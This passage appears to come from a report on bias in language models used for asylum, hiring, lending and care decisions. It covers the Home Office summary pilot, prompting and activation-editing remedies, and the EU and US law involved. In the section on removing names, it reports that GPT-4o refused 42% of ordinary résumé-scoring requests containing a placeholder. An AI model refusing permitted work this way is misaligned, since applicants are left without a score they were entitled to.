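Asylum decisions often depend on whether an official believes the applicant, because people who flee a country may have few documents to support their account. In the UK, an interview transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office, which is responsible for immigration, tested two AI tools in 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other searches official information about applicants' countries. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers both tools.

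The department tested the summary tool in two eight-week phases. In the first, 60 officials used it and 15 worked as usual; in the second, 45 used it and 15 did not. Across both phases, officials logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. The search tool, which the department tested with other officials, saved 37 minutes per case.

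Specialists checked every summary before officials saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. In a survey of users, 77% of the 26 who responded said the summaries helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought they contained the right amount of information, and 23% weren't fully confident in them.

The Home Office found that the tool didn't appear to affect the quality of decisions. But the officials worked only with summaries that had passed the check, so this finding doesn't show what would happen if they received the other 9%. The evaluation also relied on officials' own records of their cases, and the department chose the offices based on availability.

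The evaluation also does not report whether errors were more common for some nationalities. It compares decisions made with and without the tool for the most common nationality and finds no significant difference. The department acknowledges that the pilot was too small to test all groups. Even with every nationality combined, the two groups contained only 334 and 95 cases. If about half of all claims succeeded, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 11 percentage points between them.

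If the tool produced about as many summaries as logged cases, the specialists removed roughly 30, which is too few to compare nationalities reliably. A larger trial could use the same check to count errors by nationality, language and type of claim.

### How a missing detail becomes a contradiction

Suppose an applicant says that police arrested her in March and again in June, and that she fled after the second arrest. A language model's summary of her account mentions only the March arrest. Her file also contains a doctor's letter that dates her injuries to June. An official who relies on the summary may wrongly think the letter contradicts her, or wonder why she waited three months to leave.

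An official could check a summary against the transcript, but the summaries in the pilot didn't show where in the transcript each fact came from, so checking one date might mean searching the whole document. If the applicant never sees the summary, she can't point out that an arrest is missing.

In *Asylum*, a parliamentary answer from April 2026, the minister Norris stated that officials must read all the evidence and case notes for a claim. This is the Home Office's main safeguard. If officials do read everything, it is unclear why a summary saves a third of the time they spend reviewing transcripts. Some users described the summary as a refresher, so the saving may come from not rereading a familiar case. It could also come from faster, less careful reading. The evaluation doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

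None of the 11 officials the department interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions. But people aren't always aware of such influence, and a first impression from a summary could affect how they read the transcript.

Both tools have moved beyond testing. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) reported in January that the search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers. By June, the Home Office was using both tools, according to Alsherif and Deen's *AI in Asylum Decisions* (2026), which identifies the summary model as GPT-4o and argues that both tools could be unlawful. Their deployment is therefore well documented, but harm to applicants from a faulty summary is a plausible risk that has not been measured.

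### Judgements and translation

Testing an LLM for bias in asylum decisions would raise a further problem, because an applicant's nationality is relevant to the claim. The same political activity may be safe in one country and dangerous in another, so researchers couldn't change the nationality and expect the same answer, as they can in hiring. A fair test would have to change details that shouldn't matter, such as writing style, or compare the model's answers with those of experts who know the country.

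Governments have also used other kinds of automation in immigration. In 2018, Canada began sorting some visitor-visa applications using patterns from officers' past decisions. Germany's migration office has used speech software since 2017 to estimate which Arabic dialect an asylum seeker speaks, as a clue to their origin. Neither system is an LLM that writes an account of the applicant. In 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security announced a pilot that would use LLMs to help train immigration officers in interviewing, not to decide claims.

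Translation can affect an asylum claim before an official reads it or a program summarizes it. In 2023, the news site Rest of World reported the case of a Pashto-speaking refugee whose claim a US court had rejected. She had said in interviews that she went through an event alone, but her written statement seemed to mention other people. A human translator later discovered that an automatic translation tool had changed "I" to "we". The case shows that a mistranslated pronoun can make a truthful person seem unreliable, though one case can't show how often this happens.

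Pronouns could cause other problems. Dari, which many Afghans speak, uses the same word for "he" and "she", so a program that translates it into English has to infer the person's gender. If an applicant talks about a neighbour who hid her, the translation might use "he" in one answer and "she" in another, and an official might think she had changed her story. A translator who notices the ambiguity can ask who the neighbour was. If the program picks "he", the official can't tell from the English text that it was a guess.

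## What reduces omission and slanted framing

An organisation that finds bias in a model's output can change the instructions, the information it gives the model, the model itself, or how staff use the text. The easiest option is to add a sentence to the prompt asking the model to be fair, but this has generally worked poorly in tests.

### Instructions to be fair

In the Bocconi study of résumés, asking the models to be gender-neutral changed almost nothing. Asking them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, Carlos Carrasco Farré told SMC España. The original gap was about 2.7% in the most segregated occupations, so the increase was roughly seven times as large as the gap. Antipov reports that the instruction inflated women's scores regardless of occupation, which would include jobs where the models already favoured women. Carrasco Farré says many companies rely on this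 kind of instruction.

Agarwal and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their mortgage prompts. The first told the model to obey US fair-lending law. The second told it to ignore the neighbourhood. The third told it to act as a fair-lending examiner and warned that using neighbourhood demographics was illegal. The table shows how the second and third affected the average gap in denial rates between minority and White tracts, in percentage points:

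| Model | No instruction | Ignore the neighbourhood | Act as an examiner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0 | 5.6 | 14.1 |
| Llama Open Finance 8B | 8.8 | 8.2 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.6 | Near zero | 1.8 |

The instruction to obey the law widened Qwen's gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points. None of the three reduced the gap in every model.

The instructions also made the reasons for denial vaguer. Across the four models, "Other" was significantly more common for minority tracts than for White tracts in 20 of 60 comparisons without an instruction, and in 35 of 60 with the instruction to obey the law. Under that instruction, Qwen gave fewer reasons on average for Black tracts in Illinois than for the matched White tracts (4.39 against 5.21), but it gave "Other" in 68.1% of denials for the Black tracts and 41.7% for the White tracts. An auditor who only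 counted reasons might conclude that Qwen treated the Black tracts better.

The instruction that more than halved Llama 3.1's decision gap also led the model to cite credit history significantly more often for minority tracts in 10 of 15 comparisons, although the prompt contained no credit information. The unfamiliar prompt format may have weakened the instructions, and larger models might respond differently.

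Huijzer and Chen had more success with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Their best instruction gave the model rules about equality, told it to act as an unbiased expert, and had it first identify the relevant facts and then decide from those alone. This cut the gap between the most and least favoured groups by about 27% on average, which would reduce a gap of 10 points to about 7. Across all the instructions they tried, the average reduction was 15% when the prompt stated the person's gender and background, but only 9% when a name implied them. The 9% figure is more relevant because real files nearly always contain a name.

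Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, tested five models on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Candidates with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale than the same candidates with men's names. Telling the models to disregard name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14 points, but this small change could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might work better.

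Such instructions looked more promising in earlier tests. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks explain part of the difference in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025). They found that simple instructions could remove bias in a bare hiring test but failed once the prompt included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer's prompt will usually contain details like these.

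### Removing names and identity terms

An instruction leaves the name in the prompt and relies on the model to ignore it. Hoffstedde and colleagues also tried using a program to replace the name with a placeholder. The program found every name, and women's advantage almost disappeared.

The two versions of each résumé in this test differed only in the name, so removing it made them identical and could hardly have had any other result. Real men's and women's résumés still differ after a program removes the names. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so an employer who turned on such a filter without testing it could leave many applicants without a score.

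Removing the name from a résumé written by a model may not hide whether the name was a man's or a woman's. For *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, researchers combined 30 real job-seekers' profiles with 40 names and had each model write 1,200 German résumés. They then deleted the names, replaced feminine job titles with a common form, and trained a simple program to predict the name's gender from the remaining words. It was right 82.5% of the time for GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% for Qwen 3 8B, compared with 50% for random guessing.

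The strongest clue to an applicant's gender was "Fachkraft", a word for a specialist that German speakers use to include people of any gender. The models used it mainly in women's résumés. In men's, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the traditional "Fachmann" and Gemini tended to use "Profi". The program did little better than chance at telling German names from Turkish ones.

The program's ability to guess gender doesn't prove that screening software would act on gender. But the program needed only about five to seven words to guess it for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini, so the signal isn't hard to find. The paper suggests that applicants leave their names out of the prompt when asking a model to write a résumé. This prevents the model from tailoring its wording to the name, although it may still tailor it to the gender it associates with the job.

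Removing every clue to a person's group can damage the text. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about Alice, who grew up in Portugal and so had an easy time on a trip to South America. Without "Portugal", the reader no longer knows why the trip was easy. In a medical file, removing everything that reveals a patient's sex could remove the record of her pregnancy.

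Redaction can also hide facts that help an applicant. In a French experiment that Luc Behaghel and others published in 2015, firms that received anonymous résumés became less likely to interview minority candidates. One explanation is that recruiters who know an applicant's background may make allowances for a gap in employment or a weaker school. The firms had volunteered, so they may have been unusually open to minority candidates.

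The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* recommends masking demographic details but still monitoring results for each group. This monitoring requires the employer to keep those details where the model can't see them.

### Changing the model

A filter that screens a model's output for offensive words can't detect a missing diagnosis. Stanford University (2025) reports that researchers who found bias against older women in ChatGPT's résumés criticised companies for relying too heavily on simple filters.

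Broader training data addresses the problem earlier. Schwöbel and colleagues measured which countries models leave out and reduced the omissions by training a model further with a penalty for them. This works when developers can state the target as a number, such as a country's share of English speakers, but it is harder to specify how a model should describe a place. More text doesn't guarantee a better description either, as the imitations of African American Language in web data show.

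Developers can also consult a wider range of people. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a model. The model Anthropic trained on the results showed less bias than a comparison model across nine social categories and performed about as well on language and mathematics. However, the bias test was a multiple-choice benchmark, which provides little evidence about omissions in open-ended text.

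Using varied raters also makes little difference if training then amplifies the majority's preference, so the training method has to preserve their disagreement as well as record it.

Karvonen and Marks edited the model's internal representations instead. As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The researchers compared average activations for texts that differed in race or gender, which gave them a direction associated with that trait. While the model ran, a program moved every activation to a neutral point along that direction:

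```
new activation  =  old activation − (old activation · u − m) × u
```

Here u is the direction, with a length of 1, and m is the midpoint between the two groups. The dot product "old activation · u" gives the activation's position along u. If a man's name puts it at +3 and a woman's at −1, m is +1. The edit moves both to +1 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In realistic hiring tests, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, favouring Black and female candidates. After the edit, the gaps were typically under 1% and always under 2.5%, and the models performed nearly as well as before on other tasks. The edit worked much better than any of the instructions.

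The method requires access to the model's internals, so a council that uses an OpenAI model through the internet can't apply it, though OpenAI could. The tests measured decisions about applicants and didn't check whether summaries left out different facts. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2019 paper by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg, which found that similar edits to older word representations mostly hid the bias rather than removing it, because related words stayed close together. Karvonen and Marks measured decisions directly, so this objection applies less to their hiring results than to a claim that the edit removes every trace of race or gender.

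Anthis and colleagues also point out that a model needs information about gender for some tasks, such as medical advice. A permanent edit could therefore improve hiring decisions but make medical advice worse. Because the edit takes place while the model runs and isn't permanent, a developer could turn it on for hiring and leave it off for medical advice.

### Overcorrection

In February 2024, users found that Google's Gemini varied the race and gender of people in images even when they requested soldiers or political figures from historical settings where nearly all had been men of European descent. Google paused the generation of images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

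Such an image can itself leave out an injustice. A picture of a racially mixed US Senate in 1850 hides the fact that the Senate excluded Black people and women. A varied group is a sensible default for a request like "a doctor", where the user hasn't specified who to show, but Google had applied the same rule to historical requests, where the image should match the facts.

Hiring tests provide less visible examples. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reported bias against men in résumé scoring and called it "overdebiasing". According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, seven of the ten models in that study were significantly biased against men in at least one industry. Both groups link this to attempts to remove bias, but neither compared the same model with and without debiasing training, so the cause remains uncertain.

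Deliberately slanted suggestions might still be useful against a known human bias. *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026) tested a writing assistant that completed recruiters' sentences about candidates. One version suggested warm qualities such as "supportive" for women, and another suggested traits associated with men. The second version can reduce gender bias. But if it offers the same flattering word for every woman, the evaluation still doesn't reflect what the candidate has done. Suggesting that the recruiter cite an achievement from the résumé would be safer.

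### Several viewpoints, or the user's own

Correcting a model towards one target doesn't help when people reasonably disagree about the target. Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to build models that serve people with different values. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and others describe three forms. The earlier example of what a bride wears, in which 3% of the training text mentioned Nigerian aso-oke cloth, shows how they differ:

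| Form | What the model does | Answer about the bride |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overton | Gives the range of reasonable answers in one reply | Describes a gown, a sari, a qipao and aso-oke |
| Steerable | Answers from a perspective that the user selects | Describes aso-oke to someone planning a Yoruba wedding |
| Distributional | Varies its replies in proportion to a population's views | Mentions aso-oke in about 3% of replies |

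The first form, named after the Overton window (the range of opinions a society considers acceptable), is the most useful for someone who doesn't know the alternatives. The distributional form suits stories or simulated surveys, but each user still gets only one answer, and for 97% of them that answer doesn't mention aso-oke. Sorensen and others also found evidence that ordinary post-training can move a model's answers further from the distribution of human opinion.

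The main danger of the Overton form is false balance. If someone asks whether vaccines cause autism, giving equal space to both answers would misrepresent the evidence. The definition covers only "reasonable" answers, but someone must still decide which ones qualify, and that decision is open to the same dispute over neutrality. Reporting how much support each view has, and among whom, can reduce the problem. Without this information, a list of four views can make a fringe opinion look as common as the others.

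The steerable form risks stereotyping the user. A model might assume from the name Maria that a user asking about divorce wants a Catholic view, even though she hasn't asked for one. Even when users state their community, the model may give them a stereotyped version of its views, as in Anthropic's 2023 survey test. Members of any community also disagree among themselves.

Adapting to users can also create omissions. If a model gives a conservative user only conservative arguments, it leaves out the arguments that user is least likely to have heard. The model could instead adapt its examples and vocabulary but still include the strongest opposing argument.

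None of these forms of pluralism replaces completeness in a case file. An assessor reading about Mrs Smith doesn't need several perspectives on whether she broke a bone in her neck. Pluralism is more useful for the part of the file that interprets facts. If she has refused help three times, the summary could record that her social worker thought this unwise and that she said she valued her privacy.

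### Changing how people use the text

Most organisations cite human review as the safeguard when someone raises concerns about bias, according to TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. But reviewers in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues mostly followed biased advice, so a reviewer needs a more specific task than approving the output.

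When each sentence in a summary links to the matching passage in the source, a reviewer can easily find invented claims because they have no matching passage. The links don't reveal omissions, since they cover only what the summary includes. To find omissions, the reviewer or a second program has to list the source's important facts and look for each one in the summary.

Another option is to restrict the model to copying sentences from the source. Huijzer and Chen included an instruction like this among their remedies for summaries, but their summaries had too little bias to show whether it helped. Copying limits linguistic bias because the model can't replace "unable to walk" with "needs some help". It doesn't address inclusion bias, since the model still selects which sentences to copy. For example, Steen and Markert's "Sexist" program worked entirely by selecting sentences.

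A checklist of required facts deals with this more directly. A care summary might have to cover mobility, recent falls, medication, memory and who helps at home, with "not recorded" as a permitted entry. If Mrs Smith's fall is missing, the assessor sees a gap instead of a fluent paragraph that seems complete. In tests by Afane and colleagues, a similar procedure made models much better at recognising incomplete benefit claims. But a checklist can't cover everything, and staff may stop looking for facts that aren't on it. It works best when it ends with an open question about anything unusual.

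The person the text describes is often the only one who knows what is missing. Before an official uses a summary, an asylum seeker could read it in her own language and point out that it omits her second arrest. This safeguard is weaker for someone who has dementia, fears the authorities or doesn't know which facts matter legally. People also tend to accept fluent text, as most writers did in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues. Staff could ask the person to name the most important facts before showing them the draft, then compare the draft with those facts.

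In the Bocconi study, fuller details made the résumés less slanted, but Antipov reports that the bias in scoring remained. Applicants can therefore help reduce the slant by supplying more detail, but they depend on the employer to fix the scoring.

The employer or council can also test several models on the task itself before choosing one. Rickman's results for Gemma and Llama 3 show how much this choice can matter, even between free models of similar size. But small trials can miss important differences. If a model left out a serious need in 10% of men's summaries and 15% of women's, a council comparing separate samples of men and women would need about 680 summaries of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Counterfactual pairs can reduce this number because they remove differences between cases.

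Fairness tests should cover the whole process. Anthis and colleagues explain that two programs can each pass a test and still produce unfair results when one uses the other's output. For example, a program that writes résumés might describe men and women differently but equally favourably, and a screening program that seems fair might then give higher scores only for the words used to describe men. The Bocconi researchers recommend testing every stage and testing each occupation separately. An organisation also has to repeat the tests when it changes the prompt or the supplier updates the model.

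### Whether an LLM can be certified fair

Anthis and colleagues argue that nobody can make a general-purpose LLM fair across all its uses, even with better data and measurements. One reason is that different uses have different requirements. A lender should ignore an applicant's gender, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, and a user who wants help writing an email about sexism needs the model to understand sexism.

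Another reason is that a program can be fair in one population and unfair in another. Suppose a program approves 80% of applicants with steady jobs and 40% of those without. In one town, half of group A and half of group B have steady jobs, so the program approves 60% of each. In a second town, 70% of group A and 30% of group B have steady jobs. There, the program approves 68% of group A and 52% of group B, so a certificate of equal approval rates from the first town would be wrong. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lechner and others that no nontrivial model can be fair across every possible population.

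An LLM also has no fixed list of users, tasks or traits to check. Testing 10 traits in 50 tasks and 20 countries would take 10,000 tests, and more to cover combinations such as older Black women. Outsiders can't examine the training data of most leading models either.

Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that a new definition of fairness might avoid some of the difficulties. Their argument doesn't imply that all models are equally biased or that testing is pointless. They recommend tests for specific contexts and want developers to share information about how people use their models, so that researchers can test realistic cases. They also suggest using AI to run more tests than people could, but warn that the AI may share the blind spots of the model it checks.

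In practice, an organisation needs to test a model only for its own use, not certify it for every use. A council, for example, can test whether a particular version of a model, with a particular prompt, leaves out serious needs more often for women than for men when it summarises the council's care notes. It can then publish the size of any gap, along with the smallest gap the test could have detected. A hospital or bank using the same model would have to run its own test, because the council's result wouldn't apply there.

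## What discrimination and AI law covers

Discrimination law recognises two main kinds of claim. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as sex or race. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule puts a group at a disadvantage and the organisation can't justify using it. British and EU law have similar concepts, called direct and indirect discrimination.

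The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power*. Duke Power, a North Carolina company, required a high-school diploma for its better jobs. This excluded far more Black applicants than White ones, and the company couldn't show that a diploma made anyone better at the work.

### One summary under both tests

In Rickman's study, Gemma wrote that Mr Smith was "unable to meet his needs at home" and that Mrs Smith, whose notes were identical, "requires assistance with daily living activities". An assessor relying on Mrs Smith's summary could approve fewer hours of care for her than Mr Smith would have received.

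The counterfactual pair is good evidence of disparate treatment, because only the gender differed. But for such a claim, US law generally requires proof that the organisation meant to discriminate, and a council that bought the software to save time probably didn't. Its defence would be weaker if it learned of the gap and kept using the software.

Direct discrimination in Britain doesn't require a bad motive. In a 1990 case, a council let people of pensionable age swim free, which at the time meant women from 60 and men from 65. Mr James had to pay and his wife did not, though both were 61. The House of Lords ruled in his favour because he would have swum free if he had been a woman. Mrs Smith could similarly argue that a man with the same notes would have received more care. It is less clear that a vaguer sentence would count as worse treatment if her hours of care were unaffected.

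For disparate impact, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) lists three things a plaintiff must show in an age case. Applied to a claim about sex and care, they would be:

1. **A significant disparity.** Rickman counted words, so Mrs Smith would also need figures on the hours that men and women with similar needs received.
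2. **A specific practice.** The council's use of a particular model and prompt would probably qualify.
3. **A causal link.** The council could reply that its assessor also visited her and judged her needs independently.

The council could then try to justify the practice. Saving social workers' time is a legitimate aim, but the council would struggle to explain why it needed Gemma when Llama 3 showed no such gap.

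The problem can also be hard to see in statistics on decisions. Suppose a model leaves out a serious need in 15% of women's summaries and 10% of men's, and assessors discover half of these omissions when they visit. Then 7.5% of women and 5% of men get too little care, so the risk is 50% higher for women. But 92.5% of women and 95% of men get the right amount, a ratio of 0.97, well above the four-fifths threshold that US employment regulators use.

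### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists uses in all six areas where LLMs can affect decisions about people:

| Area | Main uses on the high-risk list |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates |
| Lending | Assessing a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud |
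| Welfare | Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services |
| Healthcare | Assessing eligibility for public healthcare, triaging emergency patients |
| Policing | Assessing the reliability of evidence or someone's risk of offending |
| Immigration | Helping officials examine asylum, visa and residence applications |

The list doesn't cover every use in these areas. It doesn't clearly include drafting a police report or answering a patient's question at home, although software that counts as a medical device can be high-risk under separate provisions.

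Under the EU AI Act, developers of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life and test it before sale. Their training and testing data must be sufficiently representative for the intended use, and they must check the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it and stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much. Organisations that use the system must assign competent staff to oversee it, and public bodies must assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Act doesn't prescribe counterfactual pairs or any other fairness test.

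None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment adopted that year postponed them. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026.

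Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the delay leaves the duties on risk management, data and human oversight unchanged. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers those duties excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the delay only gives the EU more time. Meanwhile, people turned down by a biased system don't yet have the protections those duties would provide. Ordinary equality law still applies to decisions made with AI, and the Act's bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025. Britain is outside the EU, so the Act wouldn't govern a London council's use of a summariser for its own residents.

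### The federal retreat in the United States

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. According to the order, fear of statistical gaps pushes employers to take race into account, which is itself unequal treatment. Defenders of disparate impact reply that without it, people could challenge a needless rule like the diploma requirement only by proving that the employer meant to discriminate.

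The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. That December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its civil-rights rules for organisations it funds, which include many police departments.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed in November 2025 to remove disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the main federal law against discrimination in credit. Under the proposal, a lender whose software penalised Black neighbourhoods without intending to discriminate would not break the regulation. Mortgage applicants can also bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, as the Supreme Court held in 2015. The proposal kept lenders' separate duty to give reasons for refusing credit.

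Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and a president can't repeal a statute by executive order, so workers can still sue. But they have to find the evidence themselves instead of relying on an agency that can demand an employer's records.

### The Workday case

The most prominent private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. According to Law and the Workplace (2025), he is suing Workday as an "agent" of the employers, and in July 2024 the court let the claims proceed.

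In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age claim against Workday. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a lenient standard at that stage, and that the EEOC had backed him. HR Dive (2026) reports that in March 2026, Lin rejected Workday's argument that federal age-discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact.

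The latest substantive ruling came on 22 June 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), Lin allowed claims under California law, including from people who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs argue that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. Name-swapping audits wouldn't detect that kind of screening. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

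Workday denies the allegations and says its tools consider only qualifications and don't make hiring decisions. On 10 November it asked the court to break up the group suing over age discrimination, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse class status for the other claims. In filings summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its software scored most of those people. It also says the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the data contained no ages.

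No court has decided whether the software discriminates, and a hearing is due on 9 March 2027. Missing ages, as in this case, can make a disparity hard to prove. Software can put older people at a disadvantage even if no one records their age, because a graduation date or a long work history can act as a proxy.

The 2025 order also matters for other suppliers. Lin reasoned that software can take part in a decision by recommending some candidates over others, even if an employer makes the final choice. One Workday tool rates the match between an applicant's skills and a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". A model that only summarises a résumé gives no such rating, so a court would have to extend Lin's reasoning to cover it.

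### City and state rules

New York City has enforced an audit law for hiring software since July 2023. Employers must have an independent auditor check a tool no more than a year before they use it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates, or the shares of people who score above the median, by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by age or disability. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although it could still face a discrimination claim.

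Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, while state auditors found at least 17 among the same companies.

Some states regulate the outcome more directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Mills reports that since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

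Colorado's 2024 AI act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops that duty and the yearly impact assessments (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It focuses on disclosure and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as California's privacy rules on automated decisions (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

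Colorado's law covers jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare, education and essential public services. According to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, an organisation must notify people before using a covered tool. If the outcome is unfavourable, it has 30 days to explain in plain language the decision and the tool's part in it. The person can ask for correction of inaccurate data and for a meaningful human review.

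Individuals can't sue under Colorado's law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. His office has said it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) that this promise isn't binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around.

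### Text that comes before a decision

Many of these rules apply only if a tool is close enough to the final decision. The same is true of a 2025 White House memo on federal agencies' own use of AI, which requires extra testing and oversight for "high-impact" uses. A program that only summarises a file may fall outside all of them:

| Rule | Test for covering a tool | Position of a summariser |
| --- | --- | --- |
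| EU AI Act | Has a listed use and does more than a low-risk preparatory task | Possibly exempt, unless it profiles people |
| New York City | Gives a score, classification or recommendation that substantially assists or replaces a hiring decision | Probably not covered |
| Colorado | Materially influences a listed decision | Depends on how regulators define the threshold |
| Federal memo | Its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Probably not covered if staff rely mainly on the file |

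The EU exemption makes sense for search boxes and spell-checkers, where full high-risk duties would cost a lot and protect few people. But the Act's examples of preparatory tasks include text and speech processing and document translation, where errors can lead to someone being denied care or asylum. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, and profiling includes automated evaluation of someone's health. The supplier of a care summariser would probably argue that it condenses an evaluation made by a social worker, while Mrs Smith could argue that choosing "requires assistance" over "unable" is an evaluation.

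The Colorado attorney general's office has asked for views on a low and a high threshold for "materially influence". Even if the law covered a summary, the right to correct inaccurate data might not help someone harmed by an omission, because every sentence in the summary could be accurate. A human review would help only if the reviewer went back to the original notes.

Laws that regulate the text itself can cover some of these cases. California requires police to keep the first AI draft of a report, and US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. The lenders' duty could apply to the unexplained "Other" that Mistral 7B produced in the audit by Agarwal and colleagues.

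### The federal order on "woke AI"

In July 2025, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It sets two principles for LLMs that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means models should answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means they should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

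The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Contracts for LLMs must require compliance with both principles. At a minimum, agencies should obtain the supplier's acceptable-use policy, model documentation, user guidance and a way to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't set a minimum neutrality score for models.

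Supporters of the order want the government to avoid paying for models that sacrifice accuracy for a political aim. The order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and the US founders, an error that critics of the order can also recognise. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, called the approach fairly light-touch because developers can comply largely by disclosing how they steer a model. The order also lets them sell other models to private customers.

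Critics object that the order defines neutrality by naming one side's ideas as the threat. The order names only DEI as an example of a dogma, and lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts it says DEI introduces into AI. EFF argues that the order will discourage companies from reducing bias and make models less accurate. Because developers often sell the same model to everyone, changes made to win federal contracts could also affect the public.

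The two principles could conflict. Suppose a federal employee asks whether US employers discriminate by race. An accurate answer would include the experiment with 83,000 applications, in which applicants with distinctively White names got more callbacks. If the model adds that some researchers call this systemic racism, officials might disagree about whether the answer is complete or ideological.

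The neutrality rule also covers only judgements that developers build in on purpose. A model that learned from its training text to play down women's illnesses wouldn't break the rule. A developer who trained the model to stop doing this might have to show that the correction was about accuracy rather than ideology.
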